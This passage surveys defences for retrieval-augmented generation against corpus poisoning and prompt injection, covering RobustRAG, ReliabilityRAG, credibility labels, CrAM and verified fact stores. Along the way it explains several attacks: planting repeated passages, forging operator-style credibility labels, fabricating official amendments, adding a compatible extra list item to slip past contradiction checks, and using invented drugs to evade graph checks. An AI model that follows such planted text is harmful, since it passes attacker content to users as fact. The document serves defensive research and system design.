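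For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG uses a simple majority vote. Suppose an attacker inserts one forged passage into the top ten, pushing out the lowest-ranked honest one. If the leading answer leads by more than one vote among the other nine passages, the forged passage can't change the result, whatever its text. With k′ forged passages, the lead must exceed k′ votes.

Xiang and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to *certify* answers, which means proving that no attack of a given size could make them wrong. With one forgery among ten passages and Mistral-7B as the model, they certified 71% of multiple-choice answers. On NQ, the keyword method answered 61% of questions correctly without an attack, but they could certify only 26%. The keyword method answered 64% correctly under the poisoning attack they ran, which was much weaker than the worst case a certificate has to cover. When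 half of the passages were forged, they could certify nothing.

The keyword method also loses information, which matters most for long answers. A biography written from a list of frequent words leaves out much of what the passages contained.

### Finding the largest consistent group

ReliabilityRAG also starts with isolated answers, but it uses them to choose which documents the model will read in full. The algorithm has six steps:

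1. The language model answers the question from each document alone. The system removes any document that yields "I don't know".
2. An NLI model compares every pair of answers. If it gives a probability of at least 0.5 that two answers contradict each other, the system marks the pair as contradictory.
3. The system builds a graph in which each document is a point and an edge joins each contradictory pair.
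4. It looks for the largest group of documents with no edges between them, which mathematicians call a *maximum independent set*.
5. If several groups tie for largest, the system compares their highest-ranked members, then their second-highest, and so on. The group with the better rank at the first difference wins.
6. The language model answers the question from all the documents in the winning group.

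The time needed to find the largest group can grow exponentially with the number of documents. But 20 documents form only about a million possible groups, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a question about the best-selling smartphone in the United States in 2023. Documents 1 and 2 give "iPhone 14", document 3 gives "iPhone", and documents 4 and 5, which are forged, give "fakePhone". The graph has two largest groups, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. The second exists only because the NLI model failed to detect that document 5 contradicts documents 1 and 2. Both groups contain documents 1 and 2, and document 3 ranks above document 5, so the system chooses {1, 2, 3}.

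This tie-break gives the top-ranked result a lot of influence. The group {1, 9, 10} would beat {2, 3, 4}, even though 9 and 10 come from the bottom of the list.

### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose the system retrieves k relevant documents, of which k′ are forged and m = k − k′ are honest. Let ε₁ be the largest probability that the NLI model wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers. Let ε₂ be the largest probability that it misses one between an honest answer and a forged one. The main theorem requires

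k′ ≤ k/5, ε₁ < μ/m, and ε₂ < [(1 − μ)m − 1] / [(1 + δ)em],

for some small constants μ between 0 and 1/2 and δ between 0 and 1, where e is about 2.718. When k is large enough, the largest consistent group then contains no forgeries with probability at least 1 − e^(−O(k)). In other words, if at most a fifth of the documents are forged and the NLI model makes few enough errors, the chance of selecting a forgery shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

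For ten documents, two of them forged, setting μ to 1/4 gives limits of about 3% for ε₁ and at most 23% for ε₂. The limit on ε₁ gets stricter with more honest documents, because more pairs could produce a false contradiction. The NLI model that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Both error rates are above the 3% limit, and the second is also above the 23% limit, but the tests include entailment and neutral pairs, so they don't measure how often the model makes the two errors in the theorem.

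The guarantee is also weak for the number of documents RAG systems usually retrieve. With 20 documents, four forgeries and μ = 1/4, the proof allows a 54% chance of one of the two events that could lead to failure. Shen and colleagues therefore simulated smaller cases, with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%. The chance of selecting a forgery stayed near zero with up to about three forgeries among ten documents, or seven among 20.

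Both the proof and the simulations assume that the NLI model's errors are independent. This is doubtful when an attacker chooses the wording, because if the model misses the contradiction between the attacker's answer and one honest answer, it will probably also miss it for other honest answers that mean the same thing.

If the NLI model makes no errors, the algorithm selects exactly the honest documents whenever fewer than half are forged. The honest documents agree, so they form a group of size k − k′. Any group that includes a forgery must exclude every honest document, so it has at most k′ members.

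Neither theorem uses rank. The guarantees come from honest documents outnumbering forged ones, and rank matters only when two groups are the same size.

### Sampling by rank or reliability score

The version for long result lists, where checking every group would take too long, relies more on rank. Each document gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system repeatedly draws a small sample of documents, choosing each with a probability equal to its weight, and the language model answers from each sample. The system then runs the contradiction check on these answers instead of on individual documents.

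The weights can come from any reliability score, such as PageRank, a citation count or a rating of the source. Google's results don't include explicit scores, so Shen and colleagues used weights that fall by 10% with each position. With 50 documents and 20 samples of two, the first document has about a 99% chance of appearing in at least one sample. The chance is 28% for the 25th document and 2% for the 50th.

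The theorem for this version depends on η, the forgeries' total weight. A sample of two contains no forgery with probability (1 − η)². If η is 0.1, this is 0.81, and the probability that at least half of the 20 samples contain no forgery is at least 97.9%. The contradiction check then has to find those samples, so the full guarantee also depends on how well the check works.

With these weights, forgeries in all of the bottom 25 places would have a combined weight of 0.07, while forgeries in the top four would have a combined weight of 0.35. In the second case, fewer than half of the samples would be free of forgeries on average. The sampling version can therefore withstand many low-ranked forgeries but few high-ranked ones, as a defence based on rank should.

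### Tests with one forged document

Shen and colleagues tested both versions with Mistral-7B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o-mini, all of which are now old models. The models answered three sets of short questions (RealtimeQA, NQ and TriviaQA) and wrote biographies. The researchers attacked them with corpus poisoning and with prompt injection, which plants instructions for the model instead of false statements. In the main experiments, each attack replaced one retrieved document.

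The table below gives results for corpus poisoning with GPT-4o-mini and ten documents. GPT-4o judged the answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for biographies, which are scored out of 100.

| Task | Defence | No attack | Forgery in first place | Forgery in tenth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | None | 77 | 45 | 55 |
| RealtimeQA | RobustRAG | 71 | 67 | 68 |
| RealtimeQA | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
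| NQ | None | 66.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| NQ | RobustRAG | 60.4 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| NQ | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| Biographies | None | 81.0 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
| Biographies | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| Biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack and did best under attack on all three tasks. Its advantage over RobustRAG was largest for biographies, where the model benefits from reading whole documents. On NQ, RobustRAG did slightly worse under attack than no defence, because its keyword method reduced accuracy more than a single forgery did. The RealtimeQA set has only 100 questions, so the three-point gap between the two defences when a forgery was ranked first is a difference of three questions.

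The sampling version showed a clearer effect of rank. With 50 documents and GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy on RealtimeQA was 64% when the forgery ranked first, 75% when it ranked 25th and 76% when it ranked 50th. With Mistral-7B and prompt injection, the attack success rate fell from roughly 22% to 1% as the forgery moved from first place to last. When the forgery ranked first, RobustRAG and AstuteRAG both had lower attack success rates than ReliabilityRAG.

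Shen and colleagues put the forgeries in place themselves, so these experiments show the effect of a forgery at a given position but not how hard it is to get one there. They also replaced Google's ranking with their own, because Google's results gave them only short, often truncated snippets. They reordered these with a reranking model that scores how well a text matches the question, and an attacker can influence that score by changing the text.

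Another test suggests that contradiction detection accounts for only part of the protection. Shen and colleagues randomly reversed some of the NLI model's verdicts, using Mistral-7B and RealtimeQA under prompt injection. Reversing half of them made the verdicts no better than chance, but with the forgery in tenth place the system still answered 51% of questions correctly, compared with 12% for the undefended system. Random contradictions still cause the algorithm to discard documents, and its tie-break favours those near the top, which may be enough to remove many forgeries in tenth place.

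The defence takes longer mainly because the model has to answer from each document or sample before writing the final answer. On one Nvidia A100 processor with Mistral-7B, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with ten documents, and from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds with 50. The NLI checks took no more than 0.04 seconds. Xiang and colleagues measured a similar range for RobustRAG, which took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system.

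### When forgeries outnumber honest pages

The exact algorithm considers rank only after comparing group sizes. Suppose the top three of ten results are genuine and consistent with each other, the next four are forgeries that support the same false answer, and the last three contain nothing useful. The forgeries form the larger group, so the system discards the three highest-ranked documents and bases its answer on the forgeries.

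Shen and colleagues suggest choosing the group with the greatest total weight instead, but they didn't test this. If the first document has a weight of 1 and weights fall by 10% with each position, the honest group would win by 2.71 to 2.51. A fifth forgery, in eighth place, would raise the forgeries' total to 2.99 and reverse the result.

Forged pages can easily outnumber genuine ones on obscure questions. Even in the standard test sets, only 26% of the documents retrieved for RealtimeQA, 31% for NQ and 19% for TriviaQA contained the correct answer word for word, or about two or three in ten. If three genuine documents and one forgery remain after the system removes the irrelevant ones, a quarter of the set is forged, which already exceeds the main theorem's limit.

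Shen and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested several forgeries at once by replacing documents that lacked the answer with paraphrases of documents that contained it. With the last four of ten documents forged, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how either method would perform on a question that only two honest pages answer.

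Results were less favourable in an independent test by Li, Guo and Xu (2026), *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*. They planted three differently worded passages for each NQ question, all supporting the same false answer. The system retrieved the five passages ranked most similar to the question and used the model Qwen2.5-7B. All three planted passages reached the top five in 53% of cases.

Where at least one forgery got through, the attack success rate was 57.6% without a defence and 51.2% with either RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG. Both defences reduced clean accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%. With either defence, the attack success rate was 22.8% for one forgery, 51.9% for two and 59.1% for three. Two forgeries among five passages can outnumber the passages that contain the right answer, even though they are a minority of the five.

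Li and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the published guarantees, since three forgeries in five exceed the limits. They also ranked by text similarity, so they didn't test a search engine's authority signals. The two defences gave identical results, which suggests that rank made little difference in this setting.

Attack success rates against RobustRAG vary widely. *RAGSentinel* reports 6% for PoisonedRAG on NQ with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 38% without a defence, while Zhang and colleagues measured 31% in their benchmark. The models and attack settings differ, so neither the 6% nor the 31% is a general estimate of how well RobustRAG works.

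Some newer defences instead treat close agreement between passages as a warning sign. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes suspicious clusters of similar passages, and Li and colleagues' method, CoordGuard, does something similar. In its strictest mode, CoordGuard cut the attack success rate to 16.7% but also clean accuracy to 19.2%, because unpoisoned passages about the same fact form clusters too.

Xiang and colleagues argue that when malicious passages outnumber useful ones, even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone, without prior knowledge or outside signals such as rank. A trustworthy outside signal could therefore help in these cases, but only if the system lets it override a majority. The exact version of ReliabilityRAG never allows this.

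### True minority reports and added claims

The same majority rule can suppress a correct document even when nobody is attacking. Suppose a regulator withdrew a drug yesterday and its notice is the top search result, while six older pages describe the drug as available. The notice contradicts all six, so the algorithm discards it. Shen and colleagues write that for questions with several valid viewpoints, their method would favour the view with the highest-ranked support, but in the exact version this is true only if the opposing groups are the same size.

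A forgery that contradicts nothing causes the opposite problem. Suppose a user asks which supplements help with sleep. Honest pages mention melatonin and magnesium, and a planted page mentions melatonin and the attacker's product. These answers are compatible, so a good NLI model should find no contradiction. A document without contradictions belongs to every largest group, because adding it to a group that lacked it would make that group larger. The planted page therefore reaches the answering model whatever its rank.

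Both theorems for the exact algorithm exclude this case by assuming that the NLI model usually finds a contradiction between forged and honest answers. Shen and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that an attacker who wants a particular output has to depart from what the honest documents say. That is reasonable for a question with one answer, such as which sedan sells best, but less convincing for requests for recommendations, where an attacker can succeed by adding one item to a list.

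Shen and colleagues tested a related attack, in which the planted text leads the model to answer "A or B", where A is the correct answer and B is the attacker's. The NLI model seldom treats this as contradicting "A". When the planted document ranked first of 50, it reached the final set for 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, however, because a model that reads both "A" and "A or B" usually answers "A". When a question calls for a list, the model has no such reason to drop the extra item.

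A planted document could also lead the model to give a correct answer in the isolated check but a false one when the model reads it with other documents. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which their proof doesn't cover. An operator could look for it by comparing the final answer with the isolated answers, which would take only a few more NLI checks.

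## Telling the language model which sources to trust

A forgery with a low source prior can still reach the language model, which normally receives only the text of the passages. An operator can also label each passage with its source, date or a credibility score, and rely on the model to use these labels when passages disagree.

Suppose a hospital's assistant retrieves a health agency's guideline that gives a maximum dose of 40 mg and a forum post that gives 80 mg. If their labels read "national health agency, credibility 9 out of 10" and "anonymous forum, credibility 2 out of 10", the model can use the labels to choose 40 mg. The operator can keep the post, which may mention a side effect that the guideline leaves out. But nothing forces the model to follow the labels, so the method depends on how well the model uses them.

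### Labels, training and attention

The simplest version adds the labels to the prompt, usually with an instruction to prefer credible sources. This adds a few words per passage and works with any model, including those available only through an online service. The scores can come from professional ratings or from estimates of each source's reliability.

A second option is to train the model on labelled examples, which researchers call *credibility-aware generation*. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites 2024 work in which Pan and colleagues trained models to take source credibility into account. Each training example contains a question, several labelled passages of varying quality, and an answer based on the credible ones. If the passage with the best label is right in every example, the model never learns to doubt a wrong label and can come to trust labels too much.

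The third option changes the model's internal calculations. A language model writes one word fragment at a time. At each step, components called *attention heads* give a weight to every earlier fragment, and these weights determine how much each one influences the next. CrAM (credibility-aware attention modification) lowers the weights of passages with low credibility scores, in the heads that most influence the answer. If a head gives fragment i the weight aᵢ, and the passage containing it has a credibility of sᵢ between 0 and 1, the new weight is

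a′ᵢ = aᵢsᵢ / Σ aⱼsⱼ.

The division makes the weights add up to 1 again. Suppose an attention head gives the forum post a weight of 0.6 and the guideline 0.4, and their credibility scores are 0.2 and 1. The post's weight falls to 0.12/0.52, or 0.23, and the guideline's rises to 0.77.

This works even if the model doesn't interpret or follow a label, but the operator needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. Repeated forgeries can also cancel the effect. If six passages start with equal attention and five are forgeries with a credibility of 0.2, the five together receive as much attention as the one genuine passage.

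### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

Early research suggested that the signs of credibility people look for had little influence on models. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model two pages with opposite conclusions and recorded which page its answer agreed with. Adding scientific references to a page made no difference or made the model less likely to agree with it, while adding an opening line that said the page was about the question made the model substantially more likely to agree.

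This may be another reason PoisonedRAG works, since its planted texts begin with the target question. However, Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so they didn't test source labels. The models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are also long out of date.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write documents in the style of seven sources, ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, the anonymous forum 4chan and unattributed conspiracy tracts. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so the models being tested couldn't have learned the answers in training. Ahdritz and Kleiman labelled every document with a web address and instructed the models in every prompt to ignore untrustworthy sources.

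In the first of three tasks, only an unreliable document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different figures, and the model had to give the figure from the reliable document. In the third, the model wrote a summary from one reliable and one unreliable document, and a second model checked whether the summary contained any fact from the unreliable one. The table gives the error rates when the unreliable source was 4chan and the reliable source, in the tasks that had one, was Britannica.

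| Model | Only 4chan has the answer | The two sources disagree | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

All the models usually chose Britannica over 4chan when the two gave different answers, so they could tell the sources apart. But when 4chan was the only source with an answer, most of them repeated it almost every time, so a label can't be relied on to make a model decline to answer. An attacker can make a poisoned source the only one with an answer by targeting an obscure question.

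Ahdritz and Kleiman report that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better on all three tasks. That holds for contradictions, but in the summaries o3 had a higher error rate than GPT-4o for 11 of the 12 pairs of sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at summaries, but even when its reasoning identified a document as fan fiction, it sometimes still used a detail from it. In one case it named a grant programme that appeared only in the story.

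The test doesn't show how much the labels themselves contributed, because the documents also differed in style. A short story reads differently from an encyclopaedia article even without a web address above it. Ahdritz and Kleiman ran a second test on 413 pairs of real news articles with more similar styles, one from Reuters and the other from an unreliable site. They inserted a trivial contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. The error rate rose from 20.3% to 28.8% for GPT-4o and from 32.3% to 43.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. This fits the idea that style had made the first test easier, which matters because a careful attacker would imitate the style of a reputable source.

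Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on the news articles was 24.0%, but it seldom gave the false answer. It answered "I don't know" to 22% of the questions, and these counted as errors. When Ahdritz and Kleiman asked it to explain, it typically said that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but that it couldn't answer because the two sources conflicted. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering would succeed in these cases.

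### Repetition against credibility

Schuster and colleagues removed differences in style by presenting every claim in a table. They created 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one attribute of an invented person, place or organisation, and named an invented government agency, newspaper, individual or social media account as the source of each table. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

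Their measure is the change in the probability of an answer when the sources are added:

preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources).

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither A nor B has a source, and 62% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media account, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this preference over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour the first option.

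The models largely agreed in ranking government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media accounts. All 13 favoured a claim from any named source over one marked "No source available". They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The names were invented and had no track record, so the models were responding to the kind of source each name suggested, which an attacker can choose.

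Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a social media claim that appeared more than once or came from more than one account.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference | Claim the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| In two tables, from two accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
| In two tables, both from the same account | 30.0 points | Social media |
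| In one table that named both accounts | 6.2 points | Government |

Showing the same table twice reversed the preference in every model, even though the second copy came from the same account and added no evidence. Naming two accounts above a single table had much less effect. The models responded mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources. This makes them seriously vulnerable to PoisonedRAG, which plants five matching texts.

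An instruction to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, also found that instructions had little effect on how newer models handle conflicting documents. They had GPT-5.4 Mini write 100 reports from documents that disagreed, and measured the share of claims that some documents supported and others contradicted. A lower share suggests that the model qualified its claims. The share was 51.3% with a plain prompt and 50.2% with detailed instructions to hedge and point out disagreements. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed instructions raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%. These prompts didn't include credibility labels, so the result concerns only how far instructions can change the way a model handles conflict.

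Schuster and colleagues had more success with training. They made a copy of Gemma 3 4B and trained it to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. The training minimised

L = 0.2 × D(original on single tables, copy on single tables) + 0.8 × D(original on single tables, copy on repeated tables),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term stops the copy from losing the original's source preferences, and the second teaches it to disregard repetition. They trained it on newspapers and individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media accounts, with an added instruction to consider credibility.

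When a social media claim appeared twice and the opposing government claim once, the effect of the repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. Without repetition, the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. Initially, repeating a claim once had about ten times the effect of the source label, which shows how weak labels can be in a small model.

The method may not work as well against a real attack. The repeated tables in the training were identical, whereas an attacker can word each planted passage differently. Schuster and colleagues say they don't know whether the method works in more realistic settings. They also had the models choose an answer without reasoning, and the SMeL results suggest that reasoning can help when two sources disagree.

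An operator can act on the same finding without training by merging passages that make the same claim into one entry that lists all their sources. A merged entry resembles the single table that named both accounts, and the models favoured the government when given that table. The system would need to recognise when differently worded passages agree, perhaps with an NLI model, and keep every source's name. Schuster and colleagues warn against removing duplicates without regard to source, which could delete the agency's copy of a claim and leave only the anonymous one.

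### Accurate labels, false labels and prior knowledge

None of these experiments involved a poisoning attack. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on GraphRAG, a form of RAG in which a language model first extracts people, things and the relations between them from the documents and stores them as a graph. The paper's attack, GRAGPoison, plants text that creates a false relation, such as one linking a piece of malware to a technique it doesn't use. One false relation can affect the answers to every question that depends on it, including how to detect or remove the malware.

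Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), reports that Liang and colleagues reduced GRAGPoison's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7% by adding a credibility label to each entry in the corpus. That is a large reduction for such a simple change, particularly since GRAGPoison remained effective against three other defences, including rewording the question and drawing on the model's own knowledge. According to the thesis, the remaining attacks succeeded because a labelled forgery is still retrieved and the model can still treat it as true.

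The more a model relies on labels, the more damage a false one can do. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They then added misleading text attributed to a source of low credibility (such as a friend), medium credibility (a blog) or high credibility (an academic paper or famous news outlet). Qwen3-30B was less accurate when the text was attributed to a medium- or high-credibility source than to a low-credibility one. An attacker who hacks a trusted site, or gets a forgery labelled as trustworthy, would therefore benefit from the labelling system.

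Knowing the subject well gave the model some protection. Xu, Zhao and colleagues also asked it related questions about each fact to measure how well it knew the surrounding subject. After one misleading passage, accuracy fell to 85.4% for the best-known 35% of facts and 75.2% for the least-known 35%. Accuracy fell further, to 66.1% and 59.3%, when the model reasoned before answering, although reasoning had helped with contradictions in the SMeL Test. Asking the model to reconsider after it had answered gave 90.2% and 84.1%.

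What the models knew beforehand may be part of the explanation. Ahdritz and Kleiman, like Schuster and colleagues, used invented facts, so the models had to rely on the documents. Xu, Zhao and colleagues used facts that the model already knew, so it did best by ignoring the documents. RAG systems are most useful for questions the model can't answer alone, and the tests with invented facts are closer to those questions. For familiar facts, those tests probably overstate the risk.

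It also matters who assigns the label. In a small experiment, Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b judge for itself how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before it revised its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, or one or two more correct answers out of about 800. The result is little evidence of how well labels from an external source would work, because a model that judges documents by reading them relies largely on text that the attacker controls.

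Another of Liu and colleagues' examples shows how such judgements can go wrong. A model had correctly answered that chewing gum is not itself illegal in Singapore, although importing and selling it are. After being warned that the documents conflicted, the model wrongly answered that chewing gum was illegal, citing several "authoritative documents" that agreed it was.

### Authority claimed in the text

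A planted document can describe itself as an official correction or the latest edition. Yingyan He tested this on a system that answers questions about UK building regulations, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model. The planted text was a fabricated amendment booklet, a plausible disguise because the government does publish amendments. The system repeated the fabricated notices in all 18 answers. Some answers still gave the correct measurement, so a test that checked only the number would have marked them as correct.

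Claims to be recent seem especially effective. According to the same thesis, when Liang and colleagues tested the parts of GRAGPoison's cover story separately, the claim that the false relation was newer than the true one had the most influence. Models are often right to prefer recent information, but they cannot check a date that appears only in the document.

An attacker can also imitate the operator's labels, because the model receives the labels and the documents as one continuous text. Suppose the system writes "Source: anonymous forum, credibility: low" above a planted post, and the post begins with a line in the same format that names a health agency and gives a high score. The model then receives two contradictory labels and can't reliably distinguish the operator's from the attacker's.

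A source's trust label has to come from the operator's records, in a field that document text can't change. If the labels have to go into the prompt, the operator can list them separately from the passages and refer to each passage by number. The system can also remove lines that imitate a label, and mark the beginning and end of each passage with a random code that changes with every question. Because an attacker can't predict the code, they can't make a passage appear to end early and then add text that seems to come from the operator.

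These measures show the model which labels are genuine, but they don't guarantee that it will ignore a false claim of authority in the passage. CrAM has an advantage because it keeps its scores outside the prompt, where the wording of a document can't alter them. Ordinary software can also use the protected field before the model reads the passages, for example to withhold a low-credibility passage that a reliable one contradicts.

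The field must also stay attached when the system rewrites the text. LightRAG, the graph-based system in the building-regulations study, gives the model passages from the documents and descriptions of the things and relations it has extracted from them. The descriptions don't record which document they came from. When Yingyan He left a genuine amendment off the list of approved documents, the filter blocked its passages, but its wording still reached the prompt through the descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured. Text from a planted document can reach the prompt in the same way, and a field attached only to passages would miss it.

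An operator could have the system record the sources of each description and give the description the credibility score of its least credible source. An attacker could then lower the score of an accurate description by getting a single planted document merged into it. Keeping a separate description for each source avoids this, but it lengthens the prompt and brings back the repetition that merging was meant to remove.

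## Verified knowledge bases and fact tables

Credibility labels leave the language model to decide how far to believe a planted document. An operator can instead have people check some material in advance, and treat only that material as authoritative. Systems use such a *verified knowledge base* in three main ways:

- An *approved corpus* contains only documents that someone has accepted. The system retrieves and answers in the usual way, but only from this collection.
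- A *fact store* holds checked statements. The system can retrieve documents from anywhere, but it compares the claims in its draft answer with the store before the user sees them.
- *Structured lookup* does without documents. The system turns the question into a database query and reports the result.

Fact stores and structured lookup often rely on a *knowledge graph*, which holds facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Jane Austen, wrote, *Emma*). Wikidata, which volunteers edit, describes over 100 million items this way. Graph-based RAG systems such as LightRAG also contain a knowledge graph, but it isn't a verified knowledge base, because a language model builds it from whatever documents are in the corpus and nobody has checked the result.

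### Checking one measurement

One of the test questions in Yingyan He's thesis on building regulations concerns the width of escape stairs. The UK government's fire-safety guidance sets a minimum of 1,000 mm for a stair serving up to 150 people in a building it classes as "residential (institutional)". Suppose an attacker plants a document that gives 800 mm, and the assistant drafts this sentence: "In a care home, an escape stair for up to 150 people should be at least 800 mm wide." A system with a fact store would check it as follows:

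1. *Claim extraction.* A language model turns the sentence into a structured claim with a subject (escape stair, care home, up to 150 people), a relation (minimum width), a value (800) and a unit (mm). If it drops the number of people, the later steps may use the wrong rule.
2. *Entity matching.* The store has no entry for "care home", so the system has to recognise that the guidance calls this type of building "residential (institutional)".
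3. *Lookup.* The system finds the row for that type of building and number of people, which contains "at least 1,000 mm".
4. *Comparison.* The system converts both values to the same unit and finds that they conflict.
5. *Decision.* The system withholds the sentence, or corrects the figure and cites the guidance.

The comparison must distinguish a measurement that complies with the rule from a statement of the rule itself. A program that tests only whether the number is at least 1,000 would correctly accept a 1,200 mm stair, but it would also accept the false statement that the minimum is 1,200 mm.

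Some rules don't fit in a table row. The same guidance gives a minimum width of 800 mm for other stairs serving up to 50 people, but adds that these may need to be 1,000 mm wide to comply with a separate document. If the row contains only "at least 800 mm", the check will approve an answer that omits the condition.

A table of numbers also can't show whether an amendment exists. This matters because answers that repeat a fabricated amendment, as some did with Yingyan He's, could give the correct figure but call it superseded. The thesis recommends that each row also record the value's official source document and effective date.

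Claims have to be checked against the verified store, because a planted document supports the planted claim, which would therefore pass a check against the retrieved text alone. TripleCheck (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) compares each triple in an answer with both the retrieved text and a biomedical knowledge graph. They designed it to help users spot unsupported or wrongly attributed statements, but it could also help against poisoning, since a claim that the retrieved text supports but the graph contradicts may have been planted.

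### Results with medical graphs and Wikidata

A graph seldom contains a fact in the exact form in which an answer states it, so a checker often has to weigh indirect evidence. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, built a checker called FAITH on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). The UMLS combines over 200 medical vocabularies and contains 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relations. GPT-4o extracts the claims from an answer, and FAITH uses the UMLS's synonyms to match terms such as "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis". It then finds the shortest path in the graph between a claim's subject and its object o, and scores the path:

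score = S / [Σ e^(100 × PR(c)) / u(c) + 1/u(o)].

S is the average similarity in meaning between the relations on the path and the relation in the claim. The sum covers every concept c between the subject and the object. PR(c) is the concept's PageRank in the graph, which is high for generic concepts with many links, and u measures how closely the relation leading to a concept is associated with the relation in the claim. Each extra concept increases the denominator, and generic ones increase it most, so long or vague connections count for less. Scores run from −1, which suggests a contradiction, to 1.

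Zhou and colleagues had 20 UK clinicians rate answers to 16 medical questions. FAITH's scores correlated with the clinicians' ratings at 0.696, more closely than those of any other automatic method they tried. The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer, and 83.6% of the time it was among the five FAITH scored lowest.

The errors in that experiment were the models' own mistakes, not planted ones, and parts of the design would need to change for use against an attacker. FAITH averages its scores over all the claims in an answer. If nine claims score 0.6 and a planted one scores −0.4, the answer still scores 0.5, so a defence should act on the lowest-scoring claim instead. FAITH also labels a claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score if it can't match the terms to the UMLS. That is reasonable for comparing models, but an attacker could avoid the check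 by making up a drug that isn't in the UMLS.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues tested a graph-based check on models whose training data, not a retrieval corpus, had been poisoned with false medical text. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, 81.3% of the content it flagged was harmful (its precision).

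For every 100 harmful items, those figures imply about 92 correct flags and 21 false alarms. False alarms would make up a much larger share of flags in a system where poisoning is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, which would mean the check wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, if only one answer in 100 were harmful, false alarms would outnumber correct flags by about 23 to 1.

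Checks against Wikidata work similarly. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) matches names in a model's output to Wikidata entries, then runs a query to see whether the stated relation exists. It applied this to 76 facts about Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. The system checks only six kinds of relation, such as who wrote a work or where someone was born. All four subjects are famous, so the test reveals little about obscure questions.

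Wikidata also contains mistakes and conflicting values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses Wikidata facts to test language models, checked its harder questions against Wikipedia and primary sources. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, but the researchers adopted Wikipedia's date of 2017. Other entries listed the foundry that cast a sculpture as its creator. A checker that relied on those entries would reject correct answers. When a property had conflicting values, the researchers chose the one with the most references, and dropped the question if that didn't resolve the conflict. Counting references treats each source as separate support for a value, so it fails when sources copy one another.

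### When the store has no answer

A fact store can confirm or refute only the claims it covers, which make up a share c of all claims. If the system releases the rest unchecked, it can catch at most a share c of planted claims. If it withholds the rest, it loses a share 1 − c of honest claims.

Yingyan He built a table of 145 verified building-regulation values for a set of 150 test questions. The table covered 77 of the questions, and the system could use it to check only 67 in the experiment described below. Explanations, lists and conditional rules didn't fit the table's format. The system would have to either withhold answers to the remaining 55% of questions or release them without this protection.

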